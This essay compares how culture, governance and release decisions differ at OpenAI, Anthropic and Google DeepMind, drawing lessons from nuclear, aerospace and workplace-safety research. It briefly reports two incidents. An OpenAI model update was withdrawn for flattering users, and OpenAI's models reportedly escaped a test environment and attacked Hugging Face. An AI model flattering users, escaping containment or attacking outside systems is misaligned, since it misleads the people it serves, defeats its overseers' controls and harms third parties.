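# How culture and organisation differ between frontier AI labs, and what the differences do to safety and competitive position

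## What is a lab's culture, and how could it matter?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are frontier labs, meaning companies that train some of the most capable artificial intelligence models. They build similar products, chiefly large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text to write, code and carry out tasks), and compete for many of the same customers. But they have different owners, origins and habits, and people who follow the industry often use those differences to explain why one lab releases better models, has fewer accidents or earns more. Some of these explanations may be right, but they are hard to test because, once a lab has succeeded or failed, almost any fact about it can be called "culture" and used to explain the result.

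### The three labs

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a nonprofit research company. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) promised to work for humanity's benefit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Backers including Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Amazon Web Services had committed $1 billion, of which OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the next few years. In 2019 it set up a for-profit business. That business is now a public benefit corporation, a US for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, still controls it, according to OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*.

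Seven former OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. Several former employees told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the group thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly and did not trust them with such a powerful technology. Some added that Altman and Dario Amodei had clashed personally. Amodei's own account, quoted by Contrary Research, a venture firm's research arm, is gentler. He described a group of people who trusted one another and believed that more computing power would keep improving the models, but that scale alone would not give a model good values. Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees and has traded on the Nasdaq since November 19, 2026.

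Google DeepMind was formed from two AI groups. Demis Hassabis co-founded one, DeepMind, in 2010, and Google bought it four years later. The other, Brain, was part of Google Research. The Next Web described them as rival camps within the company. In April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google's parent company Alphabet merged them under Hassabis. Alba and Love (2023), reporting for Bloomberg, called this the company's latest move to avoid falling behind. In a note to staff, Hassabis asked for "greater speed" and simpler decisions (Google DeepMind, 2023). Unlike its two rivals, the lab is a unit of a much larger company and has no outside shareholders of its own.

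### Six terms

Organisational culture is the set of shared beliefs and habits that shape what staff do when no written rule decides. The management scholar Edgar Schein traced these beliefs to founders, who impose their values on a group. If the group does well, its members eventually take those values for granted (Schein, 2014, *National and Occupational Culture Factors in Safety Culture*). Ivan Vendrov, who worked at Anthropic in a junior role from late 2022, gives a small example of how staff can learn what is expected of them without a written rule. He recalls that the company brought in a sushi chef one evening, and the next day a co-founder wrote on the office chat system that this set the wrong tone and that he would rather serve "rice and beans" (Vendrov, 2026, *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*).

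Safety culture is the part of an organisation's culture that sets how much weight safety gets against speed, cost and other aims. Advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) coined the term after the 1986 Chernobyl accident. Their report *Safety Culture* (1991) defines it as the characteristics and attitudes that give safety issues, "as an overriding priority", the attention their significance warrants. In one of its examples, a manager meets staff who are worried about a delayed restart and makes clear that safety is the reason for the delay. Schein doubted that a whole organisation has one safety culture, because different groups make different assumptions about what is safe. Executives watch the finances, engineers try to design out human error, and operators cope with surprises. Researchers, product managers and security staff at an AI lab may differ in the same way, so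 a general statement about Anthropic's culture, for example, may be too broad.

Governance is the formal distribution of power, including who owns the company, who appoints its directors and who can stop a decision. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust with the power to elect a majority of the board. It also describes one special share that gives the seven founders 50.1 per cent of the votes on general stockholder matters. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who often criticises all the labs on safety, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). Formal power also has limits in practice. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he was back within days.

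Organisational discipline is how reliably a company follows its own procedures and keeps to its priorities. When it fails, it is usually because people have a sensible reason to break a clear rule. In Schein's example, a crew of New York utility workers took off their safety glasses in manholes on hot days because the glasses steamed up and they could not see.

Release quality is how well a released model or product works and how rarely the lab must repair, restrict or withdraw it. In April 2025, for instance, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users.

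Competitive position is a lab's standing against rivals in capability, revenue, customers and staff. Anthropic passed OpenAI in private valuation in spring 2026, at $965 billion against $852 billion, according to NPR's *AI giant Anthropic prepares to sell stock to the public* (2026). Valuations can change quickly. Anthropic closed its first day of public trading at about $1.76 trillion, and nine days later Nolan put its value closer to $1 trillion. Which lab is ahead also depends on the market. Lewis-Kraus, in *What Is Claude?*, found Anthropic dominant among business customers but behind OpenAI among consumers.

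### Five routes from organisation to outcome

A lab's culture or governance structure affects safety or profit only if it changes somebody's decisions. Studies of industrial disasters suggest which features to look for. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) lists "no bad news" cultures, permanent rush work and weak internal controls among the preconditions of disaster, and argues that accidents can happen even when every component works as intended. (Smart works at Google Research, though the criticism covers the whole industry.) At AI labs, culture and governance could plausibly affect decisions in five ways.

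**Who joins and who stays.** A lab that attracts people worried about AI risk may make more cautious decisions. The IAEA's advisers wanted nuclear operators to weigh attitudes to safety in hiring and promotion, and early Anthropic seems to have done something similar. A recruiter asked Vendrov to pledge two-thirds of his equity to charity, and he could not tell whether the job depended on his agreeing. The lab still attracts some worried people. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, describes moving from a grant-making foundation to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude (he showed the post to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it). If staff views affect a lab's caution, people with similar offers should choose between labs according to their views on risk and, more importantly, a lab's decisions should change when its mix of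 staff changes. If a lab full of worried people releases the same models on the same dates as other labs, the difference in staff has not led to a different outcome.

**Whether bad news travels upward.** Somebody usually knows about a fault before it does damage, and that knowledge has to reach someone who can act on it. The nuclear advisers warned managers against punishing errors in a way that encourages staff to hide them. At a lab where this works, we would expect staff to report many small faults, executives to learn of problems before journalists do, and plans to change as a result. Incident counts are therefore hard to interpret, since a lab whose staff report everything will record more incidents than one whose staff keep quiet. It also isn't enough for leaders to welcome criticism. Vendrov describes Anthropic's leaders as "very responsive to criticism", but says in the same passage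 that he suppressed his doubts about the company's research.

The people who review a release need independence from the team that wants to ship it, and enough time to find problems. Kroll and colleagues observe that organisations often see safety work as a source of cost and delay, so it is an obvious thing to cut when a rival announces a launch. When review is real, some releases are delayed or changed because of it, testing time doesn't shrink under competitive pressure, and fewer faults turn up after release. If no review ever changes a release, the process is probably a formality. Hassabis's call for simpler decisions could strengthen or weaken review. The nuclear advisers recommend clear lines of authority, but a company can also simplify a decision by removing the person who might object.

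**The number of projects competing for staff and computing power** affects commercial success at least as much as safety. Training a frontier model takes enormous computing power, and a lab that spreads it over a dozen products may finish none of them well. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, justified the 2023 merger as a way to put talent into "one focused team". If he was right, Google's models should have improved faster after the merger than before it, and should also have improved relative to rivals' models. Safety also depends on whether safety teams get the people and computing power that the lab has promised them. Scarcity affects individual staff too. When Vendrov told his manager that he could not work on the projects he believed in, the manager advised him to work more hours and do them as well.

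A promise is weak evidence of a lab's culture until keeping it means giving up money, time or staff. We would look for a dated commitment that later became hard to keep, and check whether the lab kept it or rewrote it. Observers disagree about Anthropic on this point. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, credits the company with good acts "at substantial cost" and with a safety culture that is relatively strong but still inadequate. A day later, after reading the share filing, he complained that Anthropic was playing down to investors its willingness to pay for safety. Critics told McQue (2026), in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, that being publicly traded will test the company's promise to put safety ahead of commercial success. We would check OpenAI's founding pledge in the same way, along with any promises Alphabet has made on Google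 DeepMind's behalf.

### Why the question is hard

With only three main labs to compare, a cultural trait can appear to explain an outcome by chance. Suppose we rank the labs on a trait and on an outcome such as safety. Three labs can be ranked in only six orders, so the two rankings will match by luck one time in six. If we compare five unrelated traits with the same outcome, the chance that at least one matches perfectly is 1 − (5/6)⁵, or about 60 per cent, so anyone looking for a cultural explanation will probably find one. The labs also differ in size, money and customers, and any of these could be a confounder, a third factor that affects both culture and outcome. For example, selling to businesses might make a lab more careful and also bring it steadier revenue, with neither causing the other.

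The cases are not independent either. Anthropic's founders took with them OpenAI's knowledge of how to scale up GPT-3, its 2020 language model, as *Pathways to AGI* (2026) recounts in a history favourable to Anthropic. Google has invested in Anthropic, and staff still move between the labs. Each lab also reacts to what the others do. In *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, Murgia (2026) blames the split between OpenAI and Anthropic for a race towards ever more powerful models. If one lab's caution or haste changes its rivals' behaviour, a comparison between them will miss part of the effect. Anthropic hopes to have this kind of influence through its "race to the top", the theory that a careful lab can lead its rivals to take more care.

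Accounts of a lab's culture can also come from people with a stake in being believed. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher whose new organisation sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Anthropic's spokesperson told her that the company puts safety and humans at the centre. OpenAI calls its own structure the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry. The nuclear advisers raised this problem in 1991, when they predicted that every organisation shown a description of good safety culture would reply, "But this is what we do already".

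People also tend to describe a company's culture as good because the company is doing well, which psychologists and management researchers call the halo effect. In *Understanding Anthropic*, the financial writer Byrne Hobart (2026) admits that he was slow to take Anthropic seriously as a business because it looked like OpenAI with more caution and less commerce. Later that month, Daniela Amodei said at the Nasdaq that its "safety-first" culture set the company apart. Anthropic had been cautious all along, but its value had changed.

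Quantitative researchers can fall into the same habit. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) gave each model ten safety evaluations and found a 34-point gap between the highest and lowest average scores, but no model differed significantly from the rest after correction for multiple comparisons. The paper still suggests that strategic priorities and development histories may explain why Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon and Google scored highest, which may be true but can't be shown with ten evaluations per model.

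### Which evidence deserves most weight

From weakest to strongest, the available evidence runs roughly as follows.

1. A lab's statements about itself show what it wants outsiders to believe, and give them a standard to hold it to. A share filing deserves more trust than a blog post, because US law punishes false statements in it.
2. Insider testimony is often the only view of how a decision happened. Vendrov is candid about its limits: he wrote from memory, about a few months in a junior job, and left out what his confidentiality agreements cover. Testimony gains weight when several people with different interests agree, or when the witness has seen more than one lab. Jacob Coxon trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and on resigning in September 2026 he wrote, as The State of AI reported, that neither acts responsibly.
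3. Outsiders' scores of published policies treat every company alike, but they measure documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 10 per cent for risk culture because its policy contained only one relevant passage, a plan to update its measures over time. The staff might be scrupulous or reckless, and the score would be the same.
4. Records of conduct include release dates, withdrawn models, security incidents, departures and rewritten promises. These are harder to dress up, though the labs control much of what enters the record. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that far less is known about how developers decide to use a new model inside the company than about how they release one to the public.
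5. A comparison of one lab with itself, before and after a change, holds many things constant. Google before and after April 2023 is the natural case, with the drawback that ChatGPT had just upset the whole market.
6. Comparisons across labs come top when they use the same measure for each, chosen before anyone knows the results, over enough cases to rule out luck. Even then they can show that the labs differ without showing why. For that we also need a trace of the route inside the lab, such as a reviewer's objection that delayed a launch and a fault that users never met.

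## What do other industries show about culture, accidents and profit?

Three labs are too few to show whether culture causes accidents or profits. Researchers in other industries have studied more workplaces, including power stations, steel mills, hospitals and car dealerships, and a few have followed the same ones for years. They usually find fewer injuries where staff believe that managers care about safety, and better business results where staff trust management. They have had more trouble showing whether the attitudes or the results came first. Most of the safety studies count ordinary workplace injuries, which may be a poor guide to the risk of a rare disaster at a software company.

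### Chernobyl and the idea of safety culture

After Chernobyl the phrase "safety culture" spread quickly, but nobody had said how to tell a good safety culture from a bad one. The IAEA's advisers tried to do so in their 1991 report. They divided safety culture into the framework that managers build (policies, budgets, reporting lines) and the way staff respond to it. They conceded that attitudes are hard to observe, but argued that inspectors can look for signs of them, such as an independent safety unit that reports to senior management. They also supplied questions for self-examination, and asked readers not to treat them as a yes/no checklist. Seven years later the definition was widely known, but the IAEA (1998) thought nobody had adequately summarised how to apply it.

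The advisers' first report on the accident, in 1986, put much of the blame on the operators. Aerossurance's *Chernobyl*, a safety consultancy's account, quotes an assessment that the operators put the reactor into a condition that virtually guaranteed an accident, but that they did not break a number of vital operating principles in doing so, because nobody had set those principles out or told the organisation running the plant how hazardous this type of reactor was at low power. In 1992 the advisers moved much of the blame to the reactor's design. The accident that made culture a standard explanation therefore owed a good deal to engineering, and we should expect some early cultural explanations of AI accidents to need the same correction.

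### Organisations that fail less often than they should

In the 1980s, Karlene Roberts and other researchers at Berkeley looked for organisations that did dangerous work with surprisingly few accidents. They studied US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station, which they called high-reliability organisations. Engemann, in a thesis on safety behaviour, describes such organisations as sustaining "nearly error-free operations".

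Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later described in *Managing the Unexpected* (2001) five habits that such organisations share. Staff treat small failures as signs of larger ones, and they distrust simple explanations. Leaders keep track of what front-line workers are doing. The organisation practises recovering from errors as well as preventing them, and in an emergency whoever knows most makes the decision, whatever their rank. In one well-known case, a seaman on the carrier *Carl Vinson* reported that he had lost a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. Commanders diverted the aircraft already in the air to bases on land until the crew found the tool. The next day they commended the seaman at a formal ceremony for reporting his own mistake.

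The Berkeley group picked organisations that already had good records, so its research could not show how many others had the same habits and failed anyway. Aircraft carriers also have advantages that few companies have. The government funds them whether or not they make money, their crews rehearse the same operations for years, and they have no competitor trying to release a product before them.

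### How NASA got used to a fault

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied in detail the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) retell the case in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* and apply it to AI labs. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. Engineers saw that the rings were eroding in flight and documented it openly, but each safe return made the erosion seem tolerable and the next approval easier. On the evening before the launch, engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol argued that the seals could fail in the freezing weather forecast for the next morning. By then they had to show that the launch was unsafe, when NASA should have had to show that it was safe. Managers overruled them, and *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven astronauts.

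Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. A practice that breaks a safety norm becomes accepted because nothing bad happens for a while. She argued that the managers were competent people who followed procedure and sincerely believed the launch was safe. She rejected the popular explanation that they had knowingly gambled with lives to keep to a schedule. If she was right, sincere staff and completed safety forms are weak evidence that a lab is safe.

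Barkett and colleagues draw four mechanisms from this literature. Pressure to produce makes caution look like an obstacle. People take past success as proof of safety. Information gets lost between departments without anyone hiding it, which Vaughan called structural secrecy. And outside overseers gradually become collaborators. The last is clearest in the case of the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019. Boeing employees acting as representatives of the US aviation regulator did much of the safety analysis that the regulator was supposed to oversee, and the regulator's managers overruled their own engineers who raised concerns.

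The same paper acknowledges that its cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure. Many organisations have presumably tolerated an anomaly for decades without harm, but people rarely write about them.

### Westrum's three types

Another sociologist, Ron Westrum, sorted organisations by what they do with information. *The case for change*, a paper on aviation workers, summarises his scheme: pathological organisations hide information, bureaucratic ones restrain it and generative ones value it. Geraghty reproduces the fuller version in *Westrum's Organisational Cultural Typologies*, part of which follows.

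| | Pathological | Bureaucratic | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Power | Rules | Performance |
| People who bring bad news | "Shot" | Neglected | Trained |
| After a failure | A scapegoat | Justice | An inquiry |
| New ideas | Crushed | Cause problems | Put into practice |

Westrum was writing about hospitals, but *Westrum World* (Digital by Default, 2018) notes that people soon applied his types elsewhere, especially to organisations with expert staff and fast-changing technology. AI labs fit that description well. The types are also easy to use, because a researcher can ask employees what happens to someone who brings bad news.

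But the columns group traits that need not occur together. A lab might welcome bad news and also put new ideas into practice far too fast. A rule that no model ships without a signed review is bureaucratic, but it may be necessary for safety. Other schemes would sort the same organisations differently. *A conceptual model of mindful organizing for effective safety and crisis management* cites a review that found at least fifteen typologies of organisational culture, so one could easily fit these organisations by chance.

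### Perrow's objection

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however good their culture. The parts of these systems affect one another in ways that neither designers nor operators can foresee, which he called interactive complexity. The systems are also tightly coupled, meaning that a failure spreads before anyone can step in. Adding safety devices doesn't reliably help, since each device is one more part that can interact with the others. Changing how the organisation is run doesn't solve the problem either, because complexity calls for decisions by the people on the spot, while tight coupling calls for strict central control, and Perrow thought no organisation could do both at once.

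Three Mile Island fits his account. A relief valve stuck open, the instruments gave confusing and partly contradictory readings, and the operators acted on a mistaken idea of what the reactor was doing. But Barkett and colleagues give the same accident a cultural explanation. For years, staff had handled minor anomalies with informal workarounds, without reporting or analysing them, until practice differed greatly from the written procedures. Both accounts are plausible, and one accident isn't enough to decide between them. Scott Sagan attempted a broader test in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), which compared Perrow's theory and the high-reliability theory with the US military's record on nuclear weapons. He found a series of close calls, including some that safety measures had helped to cause, and mostly sided with Perrow.

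Culture could still affect how often such accidents happen, even if it can't prevent them all. But Perrow's theory predicts that if the technology matters most, labs with quite different cultures should suffer much the same accidents.

### What the injury figures show

Most of the numbers concern safety climate, the part of safety culture that researchers can measure cheaply, by surveying employees about their workplace's safety policies and practices. *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) combined 90 studies of people as varied as nurses, infantry soldiers, Swedish fishermen and hairstylists. It reported correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

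Across work groups or whole organisations, a better safety climate went with fewer accidents and injuries, with a correlation of −0.39 (13 samples covering 421 groups). Across individual workers, the correlation was only −0.14 (27 samples, 27,639 people). Squaring these correlations shows that climate statistically accounts for about 15 per cent of the variation in injuries between groups and 2 per cent between individuals. Part of the gap probably arises because one person's gloomy or cheerful answers average out across a group. The group correlation was −0.42 when injuries were taken from official and medical records, so it doesn't depend on the same people describing both the climate and the accidents. Workers' own knowledge of safety, by contrast, had no statistically significant relationship with accidents.

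Nahrgang, Morgeson and Hofmann (2011), in *Safety at Work*, pooled 203 samples with 186,440 people to examine which features of a job matter most for burnout, engagement and safety. Burnt-out staff worked less safely. The most important demand, such as physical hazards or complexity, varied by industry, but a supportive environment was the most important resource in every industry they examined. Findings about support may therefore carry over to a new industry more easily than findings about particular hazards.

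Neither result shows that climate prevents injuries. In many of the underlying studies, researchers surveyed workers and then counted injuries that had already happened, and workers who have just seen a colleague get hurt may well give managers a worse score. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) separated the studies by timing. Climate predicted later injuries at −0.24 (11 samples, 448 groups), and past injuries predicted later climate at −0.29 (10 samples, 251 groups). The paper concludes that injuries affect climate more than the reverse, but the margins of error overlap heavily, so I would put little weight on the difference. The evidence fits influence in both directions.

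Two other findings matter for applying this to AI. Climate predicted injuries less well the longer researchers counted them, so survey results seem to go out of date. And the results varied so much between settings that the true relationship could be zero in some workplaces. The injury counts are also unreliable. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit which suggested that workers fail to report up to two-thirds of injuries and illnesses, partly because they fear discipline.

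### Do better cultures make more money?

In *The Value of Corporate Culture* (2015), Luigi Guiso, Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales compared what companies say about their values with what employees see. About 85 per cent of S&P 500 companies had a section on culture on their websites. Innovation was the most popular value, listed by about 80 per cent. The values companies advertised had no relationship with their performance. But companies performed better when employees said that management was honest and that its actions matched its words, in surveys the Great Place to Work Institute uses to rank employers. Companies choose whether to take part in those surveys, so the sample probably leaves out some of the worst employers. The economists also found that publicly traded companies were worse than private ones at sustaining this integrity. That is a reason to watch whether Anthropic's staff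 answer such questions differently now that its shares are publicly traded.

Employees may think better of their bosses because the company is thriving. Phil Rosenzweig's *The Halo Effect* (2007) is about this problem, and its best-known example is Cisco, which makes networking equipment. In early 2000, when Cisco was briefly the most valuable company in the world, journalists praised its attention to customers and its skill at absorbing the firms it bought. A year later its shares had lost about four-fifths of their value, and journalists said it had neglected customers and bought firms carelessly. Cisco can't have changed that much in a year. If a researcher had measured its culture through press coverage or interviews with managers, the culture would have seemed to get much worse as the share price fell.

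Rosenzweig describes an experiment showing that insiders do this too. In 1975 the psychologist Barry Staw had small groups forecast a company's sales and earnings, then told each group at random that it had done well or badly. Members of groups told they had done well remembered their group as more cohesive, more motivated and better at communicating than members of the other groups did.

Researchers can get round this by measuring culture before the results come in. Anthony Boyce and colleagues did so in a 2015 study of 95 US car dealerships over six years. They tested whether a dealership's culture score predicted its later sales after allowing for its earlier sales, and whether sales predicted later culture in the same way. Culture predicted later sales more consistently than sales predicted later culture. It did so through customer satisfaction, which culture predicted and which then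 predicted sales. This is better evidence than a single survey can give, although one of the researchers, Daniel Denison, co-founded a consultancy that sells the culture questionnaire they used. Dealerships that sell similar cars under similar contracts are also much easier to compare than AI labs.

Software companies do work more like the labs' own. Since the mid-2010s the research group DORA has surveyed software workers every year, asking about Westrum's types and how quickly and reliably their teams release software. *Accelerate* (2018), by DORA's founders Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, drew on more than 23,000 responses from over 2,000 organisations. Teams with a generative culture reported faster releases and fewer failures. In 2023 DORA reported that organisational performance was 30 per cent higher where teams had such a culture. But the same person usually rates the culture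 and the results in one sitting, so good results may lead people to rate the culture more highly, as in Staw's experiment, and the surveys have no random assignment to test for this. Google, which owns one of the labs compared here, bought DORA in 2018. I think the surveys are decent evidence that openness and speed can coexist, but weak evidence that openness causes speed.

### What carries over to AI labs

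Recent papers disagree about how unusual AI is. Kroll and colleagues argue that AI systems are not so novel, and that developers who treat them as alien are ignoring decades of work on safety. They want labs to give senior authority to safety staff and to reward "curmudgeons", or relentless critics. They also reject the extreme scenarios that many people at these labs worry about most, which they consider a distraction from how accidents happen. Barkett and colleagues think the comparison with older industries makes the labs look safer than they are. Safety practices slipped at NASA despite mature procedures, and at Boeing despite five decades of experience with the 737. The labs are young, their systems are harder to understand, and the people best able to assess those systems mostly work for the companies that build them.

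Both papers argue from past disasters and neither surveys staff at the labs, which makes their diagnosis imprecise in places. For example, Barkett and colleagues argue that safety information fails to reach decision-makers, and cite researchers who resigned publicly because their employers put products first. But many of those researchers had told their leaders what worried them, and the leaders heard them and disagreed. That disagreement needs a different remedy from a failure to pass on information.

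The finding that applies best to AI labs is that organisations need bad news to reach people who can act on it. It appears both on aircraft carriers and at NASA, it doesn't depend on how the technology works, and outsiders can partly check whether it happens. The numbers from the injury correlations apply poorly to labs. They rest on injuries such as falls and cuts, which are common enough to count but may have little to do with catastrophes, even at the same site. After an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, an independent panel found that BP had treated its improving injury rates as evidence that its processes were safe. A lab could make the same mistake by treating a falling rate of rude or incorrect answers as evidence that it is safe from catastrophe.

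Speed is a more serious obstacle. High-reliability organisations get good at a task by repeating it, whereas a lab may replace its model within weeks. An uneventful release last month is weak evidence that a system with new abilities is safe. Boeing made the mistake of relying on an earlier version's record with the flight-control software on the 737 MAX. According to Kroll and colleagues, it told regulators that the software's record on a military tanker aircraft was sufficient evidence, although the MAX version differed in important ways. Barkett and colleagues therefore want fresh evidence of safety for each new generation of model.

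Normalisation of deviance is hard to apply to frontier AI because it requires a norm to deviate from. NASA's engineers knew that the O-rings were not supposed to erode. For much of what a frontier model does, nobody has yet agreed what counts as a fault, so what other labs do becomes the standard by default. The labs have, however, written some limits into their safety frameworks and testing plans. If a lab loosens one of these limits after several releases, with no new evidence except that nothing went wrong, it is reasoning as NASA did about the O-rings.

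## Who can stop a release at each lab?

Testers at AI labs can object to a release but have little or no power to stop it, much like the Morton Thiokol engineers who wanted to delay the *Challenger* launch. The testers report their findings, and at OpenAI and Anthropic the chief executive or someone close to him then decides whether to release. Boards and trusts may have the legal power to overrule the executives. Such a body has publicly moved against the head of one of these labs only once, in November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman and then reinstated him within days.

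### The board that fired Sam Altman

In 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the whole company. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to the company but had no board seat. On November 17 four of the six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. No one seriously doubted their legal right to do so.

After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Many stood to lose money, because the crisis endangered a planned sale of staff shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Four days after the dismissal, Altman was set to return, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

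Some of the best evidence about the decision to remove Altman is the sworn testimony of Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the four directors who made it. In an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, he said he had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Much of the material came from Mira Murati, the technology chief. He sent the memo to the independent directors as a disappearing message because he feared that Altman would find a way to end the discussion if he heard of it. Sutskever called the process rushed and the board inexperienced, and said he had not expected staff to feel strongly either way. He isn't a neutral witness. He changed sides within days and signed the staff letter supporting Altman, and when he testified he ran a rival lab and still had a financial interest in OpenAI.

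He also recalled executives telling the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman stayed away. Helen Toner, another of the four, replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. She may have been right about the nonprofit's duties, but it was hopeless to expect employees to agree, because their jobs and shares depended on the company surviving.

The crisis was a poor test of whether a board can stop a dangerous model. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) notes that a law firm's review for OpenAI found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, had prompted the dismissal. Removing a popular chief executive is also much harder than delaying one product. Postponing a launch would not have forced staff to choose between the board and their boss. But the board would have needed to know about the launch, and Toner, who has an interest in defending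 the dismissal, said in 2024 that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

### OpenAI's release process today

OpenAI has since given its overseers the more limited power to halt a release without dismissing anyone. In October 2025 its business became a public benefit corporation under the OpenAI Foundation, which owns 26 per cent of it. A memorandum with California's attorney general confirms that the Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the company. The memorandum also covers the Safety and Security Committee, a group of the Foundation's directors that can require changes to safety procedures and halt a release, even of a model that meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds.

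Most releases should never get that far. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, staff test a model for dangerous capabilities, and an internal panel called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and recommends safeguards. Altman or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' ability to override the advisory group. (The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, and its index gives all three labs mediocre grades for governance.) The drawback is that the final decision would then rest with a panel of employees whom the public can't hold to account either. It matters less that the group can only advise if the committee above Altman does its job.

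It is hard to know whether the committee does. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that companies like OpenAI have to publish very little about how they govern themselves. She considers the 2025 settlement stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mostly handing out grants. But many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, where, she said, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has tried to limit this overlap. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

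Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that his committee could ask for a release to be delayed until safeguards were in place. He declined to say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential.

### OpenAI's 2026 reorganisation

The committee and the advisory group both depend on the testers' findings, and in 2026 OpenAI changed who the testers report to. In July, Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that an executive in charge of both research and safety would take over the departing safety chief's role. This could help safety staff, who may see new models earlier and get more computing power. But when research staff want to release a model and safety staff want to wait, one executive can now settle the disagreement before it reaches Altman or the committee. This makes safety staff less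 independent than they would be in the separate unit that the nuclear advisers favoured.

A dispute followed over the preparedness team, which had assessed whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the company's models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026) repeated the report in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* and added that no single team now had a complete overview.

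An OpenAI spokesperson replied the next day, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and added that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Next Web, which published Constantin's article, admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment first. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

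Both sides accept that different senior people are now responsible for different risks, but they disagree about whether what remains is a team. For a release decision, it matters more whether anyone still combines the separate findings, because a model could narrowly pass each test and still be dangerous overall. On OpenAI's account, Jain would do this. If so, the reorganisation mostly changed reporting lines, but nobody outside the company can yet tell whether the assessments have got worse.

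### Anthropic's officers, founders and Trust

Anthropic's release rules come from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the version adopted in October 2024, the testing team sends a report on whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether to proceed. Before going ahead, they must share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but they don't need either body's consent. The board does have to approve changes to the policy itself, after consulting the Trust. In 2024 Anthropic gave the officer's job to Jared Kaplan, who, like Amodei, is a co-founder. A third version of the policy, with a weaker pledge to pause, followed in 2026.

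The documents for Anthropic's stock market listing give much more detail on who elects the board than on who approves a model. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement to refer such decisions to the board. The board does have a safety and risk committee, whose members are Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story on the filing. OpenAI's committee looks stronger on paper because a machine-learning researcher chairs it and it has a written power to halt releases.

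The Trust's main power is to elect and remove four of the seven directors, through a special class of stock with no economic value. The founders' special share carries enough of the general vote to fill the other three seats (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*), so ordinary shareholders can't force through a director of their own. Amazon and Google hold 14.6 and 13.4 per cent of the stock but have no general vote. They could still have influence, as Microsoft did at OpenAI in 2023, when it had no board seat but its job offers helped to bring Altman back. Several of Anthropic's investors also sell it chips or computing capacity, and their contracts give them rights that their shares do not. Zinner points out that this doesn't show that any of them has used those rights to put pressure on the company.

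To stop a release against Amodei's wishes, the trustees would probably have to persuade or replace the directors they had elected, and those directors would then have to outvote the others and order him to stop. This might work in a long dispute about the company's direction, but it is too slow for a launch due next week unless the directors already agree with the trustees.

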